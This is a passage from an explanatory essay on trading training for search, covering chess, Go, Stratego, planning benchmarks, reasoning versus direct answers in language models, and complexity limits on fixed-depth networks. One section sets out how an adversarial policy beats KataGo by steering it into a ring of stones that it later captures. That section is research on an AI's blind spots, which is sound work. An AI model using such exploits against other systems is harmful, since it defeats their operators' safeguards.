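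Chess masters who reviewed the games for the researchers provided some evidence for the last explanation. They found that the network plays aggressively and makes many sacrifices, some of them unsound, which gives opponents difficult decisions. A player with only a few minutes for the whole game often fails to find the refutation of an unsound sacrifice. In most of its losses to programs, the network made a single tactical blunder that the opponent exploited.

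Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master" to "grandmaster" for all of these networks. They point out that online ratings run well above in-person tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested such a network in long games, where a human opponent has time to calculate. The only reported games against a person outside Lichess are five wins against a player rated about 2100. The evidence for very strong play against humans therefore comes from faster games, which favor a network that moves instantly.

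### Failing to finish won games

The network has trouble finishing won games partly because of its training labels. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, the dataset records a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the mate takes. In an overwhelming position, many moves therefore fall in the top bin, and the network's scores barely distinguish them. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three moves, but it played a different check that led to mate in five. The longer mate would still win if the network followed it through, but the network has no record of its previous moves and may switch to another winning line on the next turn. If it switches often enough, it can draw or even lose.

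A walker in the town could have the same problem if the screens at the junctions showed only whether the hospital could still be reached from each exit. It could be reached from all of them, so the walker could follow correct information all day without arriving. A search would help by finding a complete route to the hospital. Better labels, such as the number of moves to mate in chess, or a memory of the route already chosen would also help.

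Ruoss and colleagues handled the problem by calling Stockfish. If all of the network's top five moves have a predicted chance of winning above 99%, and Stockfish also evaluates the position as won, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. They added another rule for repetition. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input doesn't include earlier positions, so the program checks whether a move would cause a third occurrence and, if so, sets its value to 50%. These are small repairs, and the first applies only when the game should already be won, but the network's results against people and programs do include some help from a search engine.

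### Exchanging training for search

More training and more search both make a program stronger, so a developer can trade one for the other. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off by training AlphaZero to play Hex on boards of different sizes. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could play just as well using about one-fifteenth of the computation per move, down to a minimum of one simulation.

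At that rate, replacing AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move with one would cut the computation per move by a factor of roughly 800 and require about 300 times as much training. If the original training used as much computation as playing a billion moves with search, the longer training would save computation overall only after nearly 300 billion moves. Amortization therefore suits a system that answers an enormous number of similar questions better than one that faces a few unusual ones.

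Jones was surprised at first that computation during training and computation during play could replace each other so easily, because he had expected play to need much less computation. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across the whole range of positions. This may also be why search can help so much even when a network has trained on billions of examples.

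Hex has very simple rules, and Jones warns that the smooth relationships he found might not hold in other games. There is some evidence that part of the pattern does. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that in Hex, Elo rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, and that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. These results concern how playing strength improves with training, and the trade-off between training and search could still differ from game to game.

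### Games with hidden information

Stratego suits a policy that answers directly because its pieces are hidden. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash, which uses no search, ranked in the top three on the Gravon games platform, both for that year and of all time. Earlier programs had barely reached amateur level.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) has since brought search back to Stratego with Ataraxos, a program that combines self-play training with search during play. The same techniques produced programs for the cooperative card game Hanabi and for dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game. Ataraxos also uses new training methods, so it doesn't show how much of its strength comes from search. But it does show that hidden information doesn't rule out search. The belief that it did had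 been one of the better reasons to expect direct policies to win in such games.

Direct policies fared better in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a map they can only partly see. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer policy with plain policy gradients, rewarding it only for winning. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. The agent appears to act from its policy alone, and the game runs in real time, which leaves little opportunity for a long search.

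So a policy without search can be better than every human at a complicated game. This is consistent with the chess results because the opponents in Generals.io were people, who also have little time to think, while the chess networks faced programs that search thousands or millions of positions.

### The strongest searchless chess networks

The best results without search in chess now come from Leela's transformer networks, which use a design called Chessformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, describes an early version, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The network represents the board as 64 squares and adjusts how strongly each square influences the others based on the position. This suits chess because distant squares can be closely connected, as when a bishop's diagonal links opposite corners.

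Chessformer learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. It has 191 million parameters, fewer than the largest ChessBench network. In a tournament that fixed the ChessBench network's rating at 2299, Chessformer reached 2374 when it played its policy's top move and 2466 when it used its values to compare all the legal moves. Playing the policy's top move takes only about one fifty-sixth of the computation that the ChessBench network uses to choose a move, and Chessformer should still score about 61% against that network this way.

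The 2466 can't be reliably compared with AlphaZero's 2470 with search, because the two ratings come from different tournaments. A large convolutional Leela network scored 2096 as a policy in the Chessformer tournament, and a similar one scored 196 points higher, at 2292, in the ChessBench tournament.

A stronger network also improves an engine that uses search. When Monroe and colleagues replaced the convolutional network in the complete Leela engine with Chessformer, the engine gained over 100 Elo points. Engines with Chessformer networks later won three computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Without search, the new network's policy was 278 Elo points stronger than the old one's. The gain with search was smaller, perhaps because the search was already correcting many of the weaker network's mistakes. Very strong programs also draw a large share of their games, which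 compresses the differences between their ratings.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the released Chessformer network for playing without search. The network had originally learned to predict a search's choices in positions from games played with search, which isn't quite the same task as choosing good moves without search. They therefore had it play against itself without search and adjusted it according to its predicted and actual results. Their best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points, which raises the expected score against the original from 50% to about 52%. They tried many versions, so some of that gain is probably luck.

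The network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of about 232,000 puzzle positions, and in 71% of those, the correct move was its second choice. The new training often turned these second choices into first choices. But it didn't repair a single mistake in the 390 positions where the original network had given the correct move a probability below 5%, which again shows the limit on trial and error. A search has less trouble with such mistakes because the right move is usually near the top of the network's list, so looking far enough along the first few candidates can often find it.

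In another experiment, the researchers trained the network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the best in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for results in whole games. Similarly, in the ChessBench table, the ChessBench network solves almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but has a tournament rating 171 points lower.

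### How accuracy falls with depth

A network's average strength can hide a lot of unreliability. Forced mates are a useful test of reliability because the correct answer is not in dispute and the number of moves to mate measures how far ahead a player would have to look. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tested BT4, the Chessformer network that Leela released, without search on mates in one to five moves. Miłosz and colleagues later repeated the test with the same network but scored the puzzles differently, so the rows are not directly comparable.

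| Test of BT4 without search | Mate in 1 | Mate in 2 | Mate in 3 | Mate in 4 | Mate in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 99.6% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 77.6% | 70.7% |
| Miłosz and colleagues | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

A longer mate requires more correct moves, so some of this decline would occur even if every move were equally easy. We can estimate how much from the second row. Miłosz and colleagues count a puzzle as solved only if the network's top move preserves the mate at every turn. After a correct first move in a mate in five, the network faces a mate in four. If these are about as hard as the other mates in four, the accuracy on the first move alone is 58.0 divided by 77.2, or about 75%. The same calculation gives 83% for the first move of a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two. So the first move also gets harder as the mate gets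 longer.

Without search, a network can miss even a mate in one. An accuracy of 99.6% means about 80 failures in the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles that Lin and colleagues used. In one position they describe, a queen move delivers mate, but BT4 gives it a probability of 28.8% and prefers a pawn capture at 35.8%. When they remove one of White's own pawns, which seems unrelated to the mate, the probability of the queen move rises to 91.7%.

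A program that searches would find this mate easily, because it only has to try the queen move once and check the rules to see that the game is over, without an estimate from the network. For someone who relies on an adviser, a mistake like this is more worrying than a slightly inferior move in a difficult position. Such mistakes are rare, but the person couldn't predict them from how well the adviser usually plays.

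### Unfamiliar positions

A network's performance can drop on positions unlike those it was trained on. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960, which differs from ordinary chess only in the random starting order of the back-rank pieces and the rules for castling. Its rating against other programs was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. The two ratings come from different groups of games, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but 515 points is a lot for such a small change to the game.

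A larger network seems to play unfamiliar positions better, though still not as well as an engine that searches. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), trained a network with 270 million parameters and tested it on positions very unlike those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves, and it often found good ones in unusual puzzles. In variants such as Chess960, it adapted to some extent but remained weaker than engines with explicit search.

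Search has an advantage here because it uses the rules of the game, which apply equally to unfamiliar positions. The moves and captures it predicts are therefore correct even if the network's initial output is wrong.

### Attacks on Go programs

Research on Go shows most clearly that the advantage has limits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source, AlphaZero-style Go program. Ordinary amateurs can beat their program, but it defeats KataGo by steering it into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

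Without search, KataGo lost practically every game to the attacker. With enough search to play well above the level of any human, it still lost more than 97% of games. Further search lowered the attacker's win rate, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move. A strong amateur also learned the attacker's method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

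This happens because a tree search usually stops long before the end of the game and relies on its network to evaluate the resulting position. The search predicts the moves correctly, but if the capture lies beyond the point where it stops, the network makes the same error in every branch, and averaging thousands of evaluations doesn't help. In the chess position with the missed mate, one step of search was enough because it reached the end of the game. Against the ring attack, KataGo has to search all the way to the capture or have a network that recognizes the danger earlier.

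## Language models that answer at once and models that reason first

A chess program's search is either on or off, but it is less clear what answering without search would mean for a language model. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it runs one forward pass over the question and everything it has written so far. This gives a probability for each possible next token, and the model picks one and adds it to the text. A 100-word answer takes about 130 forward passes.

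The network is therefore a policy whose actions are tokens, and each token it writes becomes part of the situation in which it chooses the next. Suppose the visitor at the station asks for the way to the hospital, and the model replies, "Take the north exit, turn left and cross the bridge." The model has to commit to the north exit before it has written anything about the rest of the route. By the time it writes "cross the bridge," it only has to continue a route it has already begun. An explanation can help the model choose only if it comes before the choice, so if the model then adds that the bridge route is the quickest, that can't have helped it choose the route.

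### From a single token to an external planner

Developers can get an answer from a model in several ways, most of which take more computation than a plain reply.

| How the model answers | What happens when the visitor asks for a route | Is it runtime search? |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | The model writes "Bridge" | No |
| A plain written answer | It writes the turns one after another | No |
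| A chain of thought | It writes notes on the routes, then names one | Yes, if the notes compare routes by their consequences |
| Many samples | It answers 20 times, and the most common answer wins | No, unless something scores the answers by their consequences |
| A tree search over text | A program has the model extend several partial routes and drops the worst | Yes |
| An external planner | The model describes the streets and the destination in a formal language, and a route planner does the rest | Yes, but outside the network |

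The last column goes by the text and the surrounding program. Whether a network searches within a forward pass is a separate question.

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024) uses psychologists' names for fast and slow thinking, calling a model's direct output "System 1" and any method that writes intermediate text before the answer "System 2". The distinction is blurry in practice. When the researchers asked the chat model Llama 2 yes-or-no questions about coin flips, its supposedly direct answers averaged 62 tokens, which is long enough to include some reasoning.

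A chain of thought counts as runtime search only when it proposes candidate actions, predicts what each would lead to, and keeps or rejects them on that basis. A model that adds 47 and 38 by first writing down the sum of the units has produced a chain of thought, but it hasn't searched, because it considered no alternatives.

Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer, often search at runtime by writing out candidate solutions in words. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) extracted every candidate solution from the reasoning that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about a set of puzzles. On moderately hard puzzles, the model usually went through several wrong solutions before it reached a right one. On easy puzzles, it often found the right one early but kept exploring wrong ones.

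Other chains of thought contain little search. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning of Google's Gemini models on block-stacking problems. The models often followed a well-known method, putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, so models that use it don't need to compare alternative plans.

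AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game to predict the result of each move. In a chain of thought, the network that proposes an action also predicts its result, so it can write that a block has moved even though another block was on top of it. Some systems therefore use a separate program to check each plan and have the model try again if the plan fails. Others run a tree search over text. *Boost, Disentangle, and Customize* (2025), a paper on code generation, lists several that use MCTS with a language model.

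### The same model with reasoning on and off

The coin-flip researchers ran the simplest controlled comparison. They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K test. The model solved 7.6% when it gave only the answer and 52.8% when they told it to think step by step, while its output grew from 57 tokens to 270.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain this. The researchers also drew ten direct answers to each problem and took the most common one. This used 620 tokens, more than twice as many as a single chain of thought, and solved 10.3% of the problems. Each line of a chain of thought can use the result of the line before, which separate answers can't do.

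Shojaee and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on planning puzzles whose difficulty they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The others involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network without the reasoning training.

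On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used far fewer tokens. The reasoning models did clearly better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model failed completely on the hardest puzzles, although the reasoning models reached that point at a somewhat higher difficulty. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had plenty of their token allowance left.

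*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote according to its acknowledgments, argues that these failures reflect limits on output length and the inclusion of some unsolvable puzzles. The point about length is sound for very large puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which at five tokens per move is more than twice the 64,000 tokens the models could write. But the models were already failing with 8 disks, which take 255 moves, or about 1,300 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed to get three pairs of people across the river, which can be done in 11 crossings. So the objection does more to weaken claims about a fundamental limit on reasoning than to explain where these models began to fail.

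The same researchers tested both kinds of model on MATH-500, a set of competition-style math problems, and found almost no benefit from reasoning when both could use the same total number of tokens. A direct model can use those tokens for many short attempts, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. But someone who asks for advice and gets 50 different answers still has to work out which one to follow.

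### A current model made to answer at once

The models in these comparisons are old by now. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported tests of OpenAI's flagship on 37 benchmarks with its chain of thought suppressed. The experimenters set its reasoning effort to low, told it not to plan or verify, and demanded the final answer as the very first token. The model complied almost perfectly and produced no hidden reasoning tokens. These are some of its scores:

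| Task | Correct when answering at once |
|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1k) | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition math | 77% |
| Tower of London, a planning puzzle with pegs | 70% |
| Abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic constraints | 15% |

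Astra's direct answers are excellent for familiar kinds of questions when the knowledge needed is widely available. They are poor when many unknowns constrain one another, as in KenKen, where a solver usually has to try a number and see what it rules out. Advising someone on a burnt hand is like answering the science questions, while making a timetable for 40 teachers who share 12 rooms is more like KenKen. The analogy is loose because most of these benchmarks ask what is true rather than what to do.

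But Astra made no mistakes on a task that requires following a chain of up to ten lookups, where each result gives the location of the next one, so recall alone doesn't account for the good scores.

Reasoning could add at most 11 points to Astra's score on the science questions, because Astra already gets 89% right without it. On the abstract grid puzzles, it could add up to 45 points.

The experimenters also estimated the model's time horizon, meaning how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. They put it between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate depends heavily on data they made up. Their suite had too few long tasks, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This alone reduced the estimate from 150 minutes to 19. A reader objected that nothing in the data supported the assumption.

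The length of task at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time depends less on the imaginary benchmarks. The estimate is one to two minutes with or without them, though the margin of error is still wide. For someone who wants dependable advice, this result is much less impressive than the headline estimate.

The amount of computation behind a direct answer can vary, even without a chain of thought. The experimenters added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each question as filler. Astra's score rose by about 12 points on competition math and about 4 on GPQA Diamond. The filler contains no information about the problem, but the network processes each extra token through all its layers and seems able to use some of that computation. On a numerical strategy task, filler lowered the score by as much as 14 points. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, an earlier study at the AI safety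 organization Redwood Research, found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, so this ability is fairly new.

### Planning problems

Planning benchmarks ask prescriptive questions whose answers a program can check.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems from their benchmark PlanBench. Each problem involves rearranging three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 steps. The best of ten models that answered directly solved 62.6%, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 97.8%. They then replaced the names of the actions and relations in the same problems with unrelated words. No model that answered directly solved even 5% of these versions, while o1-preview solved 52.8%.

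The disguise doesn't change the underlying problem, and a careful solver could translate it back. But even when the prompt included the translation, GPT-4's score rose only to 10%. The direct models had apparently relied on the large amount of training text about stacking blocks. This is a good reason to distrust a model's direct answer to a problem in unfamiliar terms, even if the model handles the familiar version well.

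Reasoning didn't make o1-preview dependable either. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that took at least 20 steps. It recognized 27 of 100 unsolvable problems as impossible and wrote a complete but invalid plan for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. On those problems, o1-preview took 40 seconds each and cost about 65 times as much as GPT-4o, which answered directly and solved 35.5% of them.

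Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was a modified GPT-4o. If so, reasoning and the training for it together raised the score from 35.5% to 97.8%, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit also varied with the form of the question. On *ACPBench*, their test of skills used in planning, the o1 models did much better than other models on multiple-choice questions but showed no notable progress on yes-or-no questions.

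Corrêa and colleagues used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, in eight domains from an international planning competition, and gave the models no tools. They also made a second version of every task with random strings in place of all names.

| Solver | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Disguised tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
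| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 is the only model in the table not trained to reason before answering. The table compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but the researchers think GPT-5 likely outperforms GPT-4.1 because it was trained to reason. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, far longer than the puzzle solutions on which models from early 2025 were failing.

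Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. It recognized some of the domains from their structure alone, but even in the four domains it never identified, it solved almost as many tasks with the disguise as without it. Conventional search remains far ahead in some domains. On problems about planetary rovers, the older planner LAMA solved 34 of 45 tasks, while Gemini solved 16.

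A model can also translate a problem into PDDL, the formal language that such planners read. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a system built around this step on four PlanBench datasets. The system raised the average success rate of GPT-5-mini from 76.6% to 91.6% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 74.7% to 89.7%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without it. Formal translation therefore helped the weaker models most, at least on problems that a recent small model can almost always solve unaided.

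### Training the reasoning back into direct answers

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* tried to train a language model on the results of its own slower reasoning, much as AlphaZero trains its network on its own searches. The researchers had Llama 2 answer a large set of questions by a slow method that wrote intermediate text. They usually ran the method several times and kept only the questions on which the runs agreed. Then they threw away the intermediate text and trained the same model to produce the final answers immediately.

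| Task and slow method | Direct answer before | Slow method | Direct answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words, after rephrasing the question | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips, after rephrasing the question | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading opinion in the question, after rewriting it without the opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging which of two replies people prefer, after scoring each on several criteria | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
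| GSM8K word problems, with a chain of thought | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

On the first four tasks, the trained model matched or beat the slow method. The judging result is the most useful for advice, because choosing the better of two replies is close to choosing the better of two actions. The trained model used four tokens per judgment, while the slow method used more than 2,000. On a second set of conversations that its training hadn't covered, the trained model agreed with human experts 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the slow method.

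Only part of the improvement came from the slow methods. For the letter task, the researchers also trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered for agreement in the same way, and this raised its score from 30.0% to 69.5%. Much of the rise to 98.0% may therefore come from learning what the task was and how to format the answer. The same training did not help with coin flips (54.5%), so the gain there seems to come from the slow method.

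Training on the math problems didn't transfer to new ones at all, probably because each word problem needs its own sequence of calculations, and the final number, such as 42, gives almost no information about which ones. In the trivia task, by contrast, the model could learn one correction, ignoring the stated opinion, and apply it to every question. Mistakes in the math training answers can't fully explain the failure. About 57% of those answers were correct, so a model that had learned to answer new problems equally well should have scored near 57%, not 7%.

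The experiment was also tiny, with 7,461 math problems compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games. Other researchers have had more success by removing the written steps gradually during training, though their models still did worse than models that write the steps out.

Astra scored 97% on GSM1k, a newer set of problems in the style of GSM8K, which shows that a network can learn to solve such problems at once. How Astra learned this isn't public, so its score is not evidence that distillation was responsible. But the score does show that the failure with Llama 2 came from the limits of that model and training method rather than from a limit on answering word problems directly. Theorems about fixed-depth networks concern limits that no amount of training could remove.

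### What people actually use in 2026

The original objection to the planning argument was about a language model that answers at once. But the leading assistants of 2026 reason before they answer, and the experimenters who wanted direct answers from Astra had to turn down its reasoning and tell it not to plan. These assistants do some planning after the question arrives, often in text that developers can read. This makes them poor counterexamples to the claim that good advice requires planning at the moment of answering, at least on the hard problems where reasoning helps most.

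An assistant that reasons first still relies mostly on an amortized policy. The policy generates each token of the reasoning in one forward pass, and training has made useful steps more likely, so promising ideas tend to come early. Valmeekam and colleagues speculated that o1 was like AlphaGo with chains of thought in place of moves. The policy has to supply the whole answer when an assistant replies at once, but only a reasonable next step when it reasons first, and it can abandon a bad step if it detects the mistake.

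## What a fixed amount of computation cannot do

If a problem has a finite number of situations, a large enough table could in principle list the best action for each one, and a program could look up its action instead of searching. Chess players already use such tables for positions with up to seven pieces. So a policy without search always exists for a finite problem, and the question is whether a network small enough to build could give the same answers as the table.

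For most tables, no such network exists. In the town with 50 streets that may be open or closed, a table of turns for a single corner where the visitor can go left or right has 2^50 one-bit entries, or about 1.1 quadrillion bits. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights holds only 16 trillion bits, so networks of that size can reproduce only a tiny fraction of the possible tables.

But nearly all of those tables are random patterns of left and right turns that fit no town. The table for a real town follows from a map that fits on a sheet of paper. Complexity theorists have good reasons to think that some problems with such compact rules have no good policy that is also compact, though a policy can be much simpler than it first appears.

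### Hard values with easy policies

*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) begins with a puzzle about a string of bits. At each step, the player picks two bits and flips them. The player earns a point for every step spent at all zeros. With four bits, a player can go from 1111 to 0011 and then to 0000. Picking the same bit twice changes nothing, so the player can stay at 0000.

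From 1011, there is no way to reach 0000. Every action changes the number of 1s by two or leaves it the same, so an odd number stays odd. In a game of four steps, the best possible totals are:

| Number of 1s at the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues measure complexity with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, whose gates can take any number of inputs. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, much like the number of layers in a network. The rules of the puzzle fit a small, shallow circuit whose depth stays the same however long the string is. Checking for the reward only requires confirming that every bit is 0, and predicting the next situation only requires each bit's old value and the two positions named by the action.

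The value is much harder to compute, because the circuit has to determine whether the number of 1s is even, a property called parity. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so in a circuit that combines a layer of ANDs with one OR, each AND has to check every bit and matches exactly one string. Four bits require 8 ANDs, and 50 bits require about 560 trillion. Extra layers reduce the number, but by a 1984 theorem, it still grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length at any fixed depth.

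Yet a good policy for this puzzle is easy to compute. The player flips the first 1 and the last 1, or names the first bit twice if the string contains no 1s. This policy reaches the goal as fast as possible whenever the goal is reachable. A shallow circuit can find the first 1 by checking each position for a 1 with only 0s before it. So a player doesn't necessarily need search just because the value function is hard to compute.

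The policy doesn't indicate when the goal is out of reach, which is a drawback for someone who wants advice. Starting from 1011, where the goal can't be reached, it flips the first and last bits to get 0010, and then names the third bit twice on every turn. Similarly, an adviser could always recommend the best available action and be unable to tell people whether it will work.

Parity is also not hard for real neural networks, because a neuron can add up its inputs. One layer can test whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and at least four. If T1 to T4 are the results, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, then T1 − T2 + T3 − T4 is 1 for an odd number of 1s and 0 for an even number. Parity belongs to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, a polynomial number of gates, and gates that take a majority vote as well as AND, OR and NOT. Zhu and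 colleagues also proved their result for a much broader family of problems, but Feng and Zhong (2023) point out in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* that networks with a fixed number of layers can represent the values in that family too.

Feng and Zhong found a problem whose values are hard to compute even for networks that can count. The player receives a diagram of a logic circuit and works out one gate per turn, with a reward if the final gate outputs 1. A good policy only has to pick a gate whose inputs are already known. But predicting the reward at the start requires working out the whole circuit. This is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't do it unless TC⁰ equals P, which almost nobody believes, though it hasn't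 been disproved.

### Problems with no easy policy

In another of Feng and Zhong's problems, the policy is hard as well. We can think of it as planning a party where the host has a list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, Bo comes or Carl stays away", each met if at least one of its three parts is true. The host can cancel at the start for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Otherwise, the host decides on each guest in turn and gets a reward of 1 if the final guest list meets every condition, and 0 if it doesn't.

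A shallow circuit can check a finished guest list against the rules. But the right first move is to go ahead if and only if an acceptable list exists. Deciding this is 3-SAT, which is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Unless TC⁰ equals NP, no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width always makes the right first move.

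Search at runtime has trouble here too, because 50 guests allow 2^50 possible lists and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. A search can at least run longer when an answer is important enough. But the theorem is mainly about the problem's difficulty, so it gives little reason to think a practical adviser would do better by searching.

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) showed that some planning problems very probably have no compact policy. If so, even exponentially long training could not produce one for them. Some other hard problems do have compact solutions. If a map can be colored with three colors, for example, the coloring is short to write down, however long it took to find.

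The construction is a conversation between a checker with limited computing power, who asks random questions, and a prover who tries to convince the checker that a statement is true. The prover's replies are the actions, and the prover earns the reward by convincing the checker. The rules are simple, because each bit of the next situation depends on only a few bits of the present one. But if a small circuit could play the prover well, the checker and the circuit together could quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class probably contains problems far harder than any in NP.

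This limit applies to circuits of any depth, so adding layers wouldn't help. It also applies to policies that earn only a small fraction of the best expected reward, and Allender and colleagues add that small circuits can be made to do very badly in a non-negligible share of situations. A short program could still find the best replies by trying every possibility, but it would take exponential time. Search therefore allows a smaller program but makes the person asking wait longer.

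### Planning a few steps to make a network smaller

Sometimes a little planning can replace a large part of a network, which is a more practical trade. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) gives an example in which the situation is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. The player gets a reward whenever the first digit is 1 and has two actions. "Shift" moves every digit one place to the left and drops the first. "Shift and add" does the same, then adds 1 in the H-th place, where H is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. Choosing "shift and add" also slightly reduces the reward.

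Let H be 4 and the number be 0.10110. Shifting gives 0.0110, and adding 1 in the fourth place gives 0.0111, which has a new 1 that later shifts will bring to the front. The best policy is to shift and add exactly when digit H + 1 is 0. As the number rises from 0 to 1, that digit alternates between 0 and 1, and the best action changes each time. The policy therefore has 2^(H+1) pieces, or about 2 million if H is 20, although the graph of each action's effect has at most three straight pieces.

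Networks with the common ReLU neurons also produce graphs made of straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer of d neurons can produce at most d + 1 pieces. Adding layers allows many more, but for any fixed number of layers, the width would have to grow exponentially with H to represent the best policy. Dong and colleagues proved that this is true even for a policy that earns only 92% of the best reward.

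If the program plans k steps ahead and uses a network to estimate the value of what follows, the network needs only 2^(H−k+1) pieces. When H is 20, planning ten steps ahead reduces the number of pieces from 2 million to 2,048. A simple planner would have to try 1,024 sequences of actions to look that far ahead, so the program can use a smaller network but does more work each time it chooses an action.

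The example depends heavily on how the network receives its input. If it received the binary digits separately, it could simply read off digit H + 1. A network with about H layers could also represent the answer, although Dong and colleagues had difficulty training such networks.

Of 1,000 problems generated at random, each with at most four pieces per action, 8.6% had a best policy with more than 100 pieces. When the method of generation was designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7% had a best policy with more than 1,000 pieces. On one problem whose best policy had 765 pieces, a standard learning algorithm fell short of the best reward even with 16,384 hidden neurons, while three steps of planning came close to it. A network that wide could have represented the policy, so the failure was probably due partly to training.

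Dong and colleagues' results on more realistic tasks were less favorable to planning. Planning improved the performance of a simulated walking humanoid, but on several other robotics tasks it only made learning faster, and a large network without planning did just as well after enough training. They found no realistic environment in which a sufficiently large network could not approximate the optimal value function. In four simulated robotics environments, Feng and Zhong found that small networks approximated the environment's rules most accurately, the policy less accurately and the value function least accurately. This is consistent with the theory, but it is evidence only about which of the three are harder to approximate.

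### Transformers and one-way streets

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compare all parts of a long question at once, but its number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length.

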